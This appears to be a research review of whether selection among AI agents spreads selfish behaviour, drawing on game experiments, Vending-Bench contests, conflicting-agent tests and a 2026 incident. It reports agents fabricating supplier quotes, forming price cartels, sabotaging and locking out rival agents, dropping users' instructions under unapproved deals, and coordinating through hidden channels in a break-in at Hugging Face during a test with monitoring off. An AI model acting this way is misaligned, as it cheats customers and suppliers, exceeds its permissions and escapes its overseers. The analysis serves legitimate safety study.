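Neither body of theory predicts that selection always spreads selfish behavior, and experiments with language models also give mixed results. In Willis and colleagues' 512-user simulation, selection in groups of 64 led to mostly Selfish prompts and low welfare. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues found that selection brought welfare close to its maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the contrast in their results can't be attributed to any single difference.

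| | 512-user simulation | Six-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4 or 64 | 2 or 3 |
| What players see of others | How many cooperated, but not who | What each player did |
| Rounds with the same partners | 20, with a known end | 5 on average under repetition, with an unknown end |
| Enforceable agreements | None | Mediators or contracts in some conditions |
| Instructions | Selfish or Collective | Maximise your own points |
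| What users can change | Model and prompt | Model only |
| New variants during selection | Random changes of model and prompt | None |

Repetition can't explain the reversal, because players in both experiments meet the same partners again. The game's known end probably matters little too, since the Selfish strategies almost always defected in the last round, but that is only one round in 20. Neither selection rule favors selfishness itself, since both move users toward whichever strategy earns more.

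Anonymity also seems to matter less than one might expect. An agent that stops giving hurts every other member, so it could not punish only the defector even if it knew who that was. Identity matters once there are contracts, because a contract has to charge a particular player.

Group size could produce the reversal. In the simulation's public goods game, strict conditional cooperators must make up about 30% of the population to spread in groups of 4 and 95% in groups of 64. The same calculation gives a threshold of half the population for *CoopEval*'s three-player version with five expected rounds. Most of the six models in *CoopEval* were willing to cooperate under repetition, so selection there may have started above that threshold. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that one player among many has very little influence over the others. Two-player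 extortion is therefore a poor guide to large groups.

The instructions could also produce it, because they determine what selection can choose between. *CoopEval* gave every model the same self-interested goal, so selection could favor only the models that pursued it most successfully, and under its rules that often required cooperation. Willis and colleagues let users choose between goals, and random changes kept bringing Selfish prompts back after they had become rare. *CoopEval* had no separate selfish prompt that could invade, so the share of Selfish prompts has no counterpart there, and welfare is the better measure for comparing the two studies.

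Repetition alone was enough for the good result in *CoopEval*, but groups of 64 may also need enforceable agreements. Such agreements would be hard to reach under *CoopEval*'s rule that everyone must sign. If each agent independently signs with a probability of 95%, a group of three has a contract 86% of the time and a group of 64 only 4% of the time.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would keep the models, written strategies and selection rule of the 512-user simulation, and vary three things independently:

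- Groups would have 4 or 64 members.
- Agents would either all receive the instruction to maximise their own points or start with an equal mix of Selfish and Collective prompts.
- Groups would either have no contracts or have automatically enforced contracts that bind those who sign.

Researchers would run all eight combinations from both a cooperative and an uncooperative starting population. They would also have to hold constant the contributor's return on each unit given, because it was much lower in groups of 64 in the original simulation. With the return fixed at one half, the strict conditional cooperators would still need to make up about 89% of the population in groups of 64, which suggests that group size alone can cause most of the harm to cooperation.

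If welfare collapsed in groups of 64 even when every agent had the same prompt, competition between prompts could not be the cause. If it collapsed only when users could choose between Selfish and Collective prompts, that choice would be the cause. If contracts prevented the collapse, large groups would need enforcement more than they need agents with better intentions.

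## Do the results carry over to deployed systems?

Nearly all the results so far come from games or test environments in which researchers set the payoffs and nothing outside the environment could reward or punish an agent. Deployed agents act for somebody, under contracts and laws, often for hours at a time. Some of these differences should restrain self-interested strategies and others could help them spread, so the problem could be smaller or larger in deployed systems than in the games.

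### What the games leave out

Players in the 512-user simulation were anonymous. A deployed agent usually has an account and an owner, so others could refuse to deal with it after it cheats them. But that works only if somebody records the cheating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on groups of Claude agents, describes agents as entering markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". An owner could also restart a distrusted agent under a new name.

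*CoopEval* enforces contracts perfectly, but some breaches of real contracts go undetected, so real penalties have to be larger. In the four-player public goods game, an agent gains 50 points by free-riding. If a court or a platform catches one free-rider in ten, the penalty has to exceed 500 points to make contributing the better choice. Competition law also forbids some kinds of cooperation, such as agreements among sellers on a minimum price.

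Human operators can stop an agent they notice misbehaving, but Willis and colleagues point out that agents often make decisions too quickly for their users to approve each one, so people can realistically oversee only the general policy. Operators also set their agent's goal, and they may never see the harm it does to someone else's agent.

Switching costs slow selection. Suppose a user would earn 100 points more per round with a free-riding agent, but would lose 1,000 points to interrupted work and retraining when replacing the current agent. The user would break even after ten rounds, and wouldn't switch for a shorter job. The same cost also slows a return to cooperation, because it discourages users from replacing a selfish agent once it is installed.

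Agents can fail at long tasks for reasons other than selfishness. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still finished most of what it started. Judged only by finished work, the older models might seem to be free-riding, although they were working hard and getting in one another's way.

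### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs simulations that are closer to real business than any of the matrix games. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each model operates a vending machine beside its rivals' machines for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and can email and trade with the other operators. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to management, which never intervened.

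The table combines counts from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) with approximate final balances from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The first two columns of figures cover all six runs.

| Model | Agreements broken | Refunds paid to customers | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $655 | $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | $8.54 | $7,000 |
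| Kimi K3 | 1 | not reported | $3,200 |

Opus 5 also invented lower quotes from other suppliers to push prices down, and it ignored refund requests after reasoning that there was no clear penalty. It proposed or joined a price cartel in all six runs, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

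Despite this conduct, Opus 5 finished behind Sol, which paid far more in refunds and broke fewer agreements. TechRepublic links Opus 5's misconduct towards its rivals to a record average balance of $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as Opus 5's average over five runs of the single-player version, which had no rival operators to collude with or betray.

One episode shows why agents broke these agreements. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest, three sellers charging $2.15 earn $19.50 each per day. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns $57.60 a day until the others follow, and after that each earns $19.20. Undercutting therefore brings a large gain for a tiny lasting loss,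 at least if nobody cuts further. Customers in the simulation were apparently this sensitive to price, since Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight.

Opus 5 matched the price the next day. This counts as a response because Opus 5 stopped cooperating after a rival did, though it had also planned betrayals of its own in other cases. Sol then complained to management and asked it to penalize Opus 5, even though Sol had broken the agreement first. No run had a comparison group without a defector, so the contest can't show how much of the later undercutting was a reaction to earlier undercutting.

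The number of broken agreements is also an awkward measure of selfishness. An agent that never joined a cartel would score zero, and so would one that joined and kept prices high all year. Breaking a price floor is selfish towards the other sellers but good for customers. Without knowing how many agreements each model made, we can't tell whether Opus 5 was less reliable or just made more of them.

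The instructions would encourage betrayal in any model, because they required each agent to make more money than its rivals, a harsher goal than maximising its own earnings. In the four-player game, both goals favour keeping the points. But if the organiser multiplied the pool by five instead of two, each gift of 100 would return 125 to every player, including the giver. An agent maximising its own points would then give, while one trying to finish ahead still would not, because its rivals would receive the same 125 without giving up any points.

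### How conduct changed from one model to the next

Selfish conduct has not risen steadily with ability in the successive models Andon Labs has tested. The company found deception and attempts to gain power over rivals in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company found no such deception. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception and power-seeking returned with Fable 5. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate.

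Training seems to explain at least some of these changes. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that Anthropic attributed the misconduct to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. He writes that the behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which is a slight overstatement because some cartels remained. The comparison is still close to an experiment on training, and it supports the view that training matters more than reasoning ability.

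Opus 4.8 also earned less than earlier models, as the selection view would predict. A firm that compared only final balances would have chosen one of the worse-behaved models. But the next comparison weakens that conclusion, because it shows that an agent can do very well without forming cartels. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of four contests. It also averaged $14,428 in the single-player version, more than Opus 5's record.

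All three newer models deceived their suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A firm that chose GPT-6 Sol for its earnings would still get an agent that cheats suppliers. Testing only how competing agents treat one another would not have revealed this deception.

According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also caution that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the contest provides individual observations more than firm comparisons of how trustworthy the models are. Because the contest varied whole models and not the amount of reasoning, it can't isolate an effect of reasoning ability.

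### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic studied a more familiar kind of workplace conflict. It assigned three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They worked for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic classified each run by how it ended. In a truce, all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. Some runs ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up, and other runs never settled.

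With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In the successful runs, agents often apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. This appears to be strong evidence that more capable models behave better.

But the figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. In a live system, even a lockout of a few minutes could do serious damage. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force more quickly.

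The conflict also has different incentives from a public goods game. Only one language can win, and an endless fight is bad for everyone. Game theorists call this Chicken. If the other side will never yield, yielding is the better choice, so an agent can gain by appearing certain never to yield. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, yielding to a defector is never the better choice. The runs that ended in passivity fit Chicken, since those agents gave way without agreeing to anything.

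The agents' sabotage counts as self-interested here because it advanced each agent's own task and set back the others'. The agents seem to have escalated in response to one another, but every run had three agents with conflicting tasks, so there is no baseline with one peaceful agent. Each run also used copies of a single model, so the runs didn't test groups of mixed ability. A truce requires every agent's agreement, and in a group with two Mythos 5 agents, a stubborn Opus 4.6 agent might have prevented one or might have yielded to the other two.

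In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by testing which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losers accepted the result. This ended the dispute, but the losers abandoned their users' instructions under a deal no user had approved. Cooperation among agents can conflict with loyalty to their users, and a study that scored only cooperation would count this outcome as a success.

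### When many copies do the same thing

When agents misbehave at the same time, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the behavior spread from one to another. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their earnings. No agent had to respond to or copy another, because copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation. When 30 such agents started a software project together, 18 gave their first code branch the same name.

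This tendency can also help agents collude. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each tried to maximise its own profit and all paid the same wholesale price. Pursuing profit led the sellers to cooperate. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

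If ten agents in a live market raise prices on the same morning, an observer would have trouble telling whether they followed a leader, agreed in private, or reasoned the same way from the same news. The order of events helps only if the records are detailed enough to show who acted first. Even then, a fast agent may have moved first without influencing the others.

### Pricing software in real markets

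The best field evidence concerns pricing algorithms, which are much simpler than language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Nobody had recorded which stations adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

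Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only where they had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had simply helped stations predict demand or cut costs, a station without rivals should have gained too.

The stations gained together at their customers' expense, unlike an exploiter that profits from a weaker rival. A station that adopted the software alone had no higher margin, so selection based on margins alone would have done little to spread the software until the rival adopted it too. The software may have learned to match a rival's price quickly enough to make undercutting unprofitable. If so, responding to the rival sustained cooperation between the sellers instead of ending it.

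Differences between sellers matter more in Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which tracked prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change prices within hours, while others did so about once a week. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products.

A small example shows how speed can raise prices all the same. Suppose that two sellers have no costs and that each one's sales are

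q = 12 − 4 · (own price) + 3 · (rival's price)

If both sellers set prices at the same time, neither can gain by changing its price when both charge 2.40. Suppose instead that one seller has slow software and must set its price first, while the other can react. If the slow seller charges p, the fast seller's best reply is 1.5 + 0.375p. The slow seller knows this, so it chooses the price that earns it the most given that reply.

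| Situation | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 2.40 | 2.40 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| One seller can react | 2.87 | 2.58 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Both keep to a cartel price | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The slow seller charges more than before because it expects the fast one to respond to any price cut, which would make the cut less worthwhile. The fast seller then undercuts it slightly and earns the most. Both sellers earn more than before without having agreed to anything, and every customer pays more.

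The slow seller in this example has no reason to copy its rival's technology. If it became equally fast and both again set prices at the same time, its profit would fall from 23.7 back to 23.0. A difference in ability can therefore last because the weaker side benefits from it. Selection could still favor fast sellers if investors or platforms compared the two firms' profits.

Neither study measures the kind of reasoning tested in the language-model experiments. A program can react within an hour by following a simple rule, and a model that thinks at length may be slower to act. The studies do show that automated strategies can change prices in real markets and that the effect depends on what rivals use.

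### Crawlers and shared capacity

Firms that train language models use crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which crawlers competing for training data accidentally took down small code-hosting sites by sending too many requests.

Crawler operators face incentives like those of people who share a common pool resource. Suppose a site can answer 100 requests a second and ten crawlers each send 8, leaving 20 for human visitors. If one crawler raises its rate to 12, it collects data 50% faster and the total is still only 84. If all ten do so, they send 120 and the site fails for everybody, though any one increase would have been harmless on its own.

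Engineers could design a crawler to slow down when a site is overloaded, but the crawler's owner has little incentive to require this. The site bears most of the harm, and the owner has thousands of other sites to collect from. The fisheries in the experiments differ because agents that overfish starve along with the rest.

It is unknown whether the aggressive behavior spread from one crawler to another. Each firm may have chosen a high crawl rate independently, or some may have raised theirs after noticing that the others left little capacity. The case shows real harm from self-interested use of a shared resource, but it provides no evidence about the effect of reasoning ability, because a crawler can exhaust a site's capacity without reasoning.

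Language-model agents can cause the same kind of overload. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. As with the crawlers, each agent acted only to get its own work done.

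### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large number of agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Although this happened during a test rather than a deployment, the break-in affected a real company.

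The agents were breaking rules to do better on their assigned task, so this began as something like reward hacking. Anderson says the agents were trying to get the answers to the tests, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Neither account describes much free-riding. Agents shared methods that others then used, and METR later documented agents that gave up their own success for the group. An agent pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do that.

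The misconduct therefore spread through cooperation. An agent loses little by sharing a trick when another agent's success doesn't lower its own score, as in the coding teams where agents copied accepted cheats. The agents' willingness to sacrifice is harder to explain this way. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. If so, deference, which developers want in a team of agents, helped the misconduct spread.

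There is direct evidence of copying, but nobody knows how strong the effect was. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. But as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to discover the others' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Many of the agents that found the board and joined the attack might therefore have done something similar alone. To measure the board's influence, someone would have to show it to some agents and not to others, regardless of what they were already trying.

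OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse cyber tasks, so we can't use the 700 participants to estimate how many agents would join such an attack under ordinary conditions. Anderson mentions a 2026 experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which harmful ideas that passed between agents were easy to contain. He suspects the experiment may not have reproduced the kind of idea that spreads in a real group.

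The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. But neither incident provides a comparison of stronger and weaker reasoners in the same group, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning ability made agents more likely to lead, follow or refuse.

### What nobody has measured

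No study of a live deployment has yet recorded what each agent took and gave, which model it ran on, and what it could see of the other agents. Researchers need all three to tell whether agents respond to one another. A shared computing service could collect this data without reading anyone's messages, by logging how much capacity each agent requests and how much it releases when others are waiting. Operators don't publish such records, perhaps because of privacy and trade secrets, but they could publish totals by model.

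Incident reports can't establish how often deployed agents come into serious conflict, because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Ten serious conflicts in a year would be alarming if there were a thousand teams of agents, but reassuring if there were ten million. Developers' own tests don't help much either. According to Anderson, the system cards published with new models contain almost no tests of agents in groups, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

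Studying selection requires a different kind of record, one that shows when users replaced one model or instruction with another, what they knew about the results, and whether they switched because of price, reliability or earnings. Willis and colleagues describe their simulation as structural, meaning that it identifies where selection would lead but not how long it would take. Users could take months or decades to get there, and the models they choose from may change completely in the meantime.

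Reasoning ability is the easiest of these variables to change. An operator could take 200 queues in which several agents share computing time, pick 100 at random, and give one agent in each a larger reasoning budget. If those agents then requested more computing time than their counterparts in the other 100 queues, the operator could conclude that longer reasoning made them request more. If the other agents in their queues also began to request more, the behavior would have spread.

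Moving some of those untouched agents to fresh queues, with their memories intact, would help the operator distinguish agents that had copied others from agents that were just responding to conditions in their old queue. The operator would also have to check for an actual shortage, because agents in a busy queue may request more just to finish on time. If customers could see how each agent performed, the operator could tell from their renewals over the following months whether they preferred the agents that took the most.
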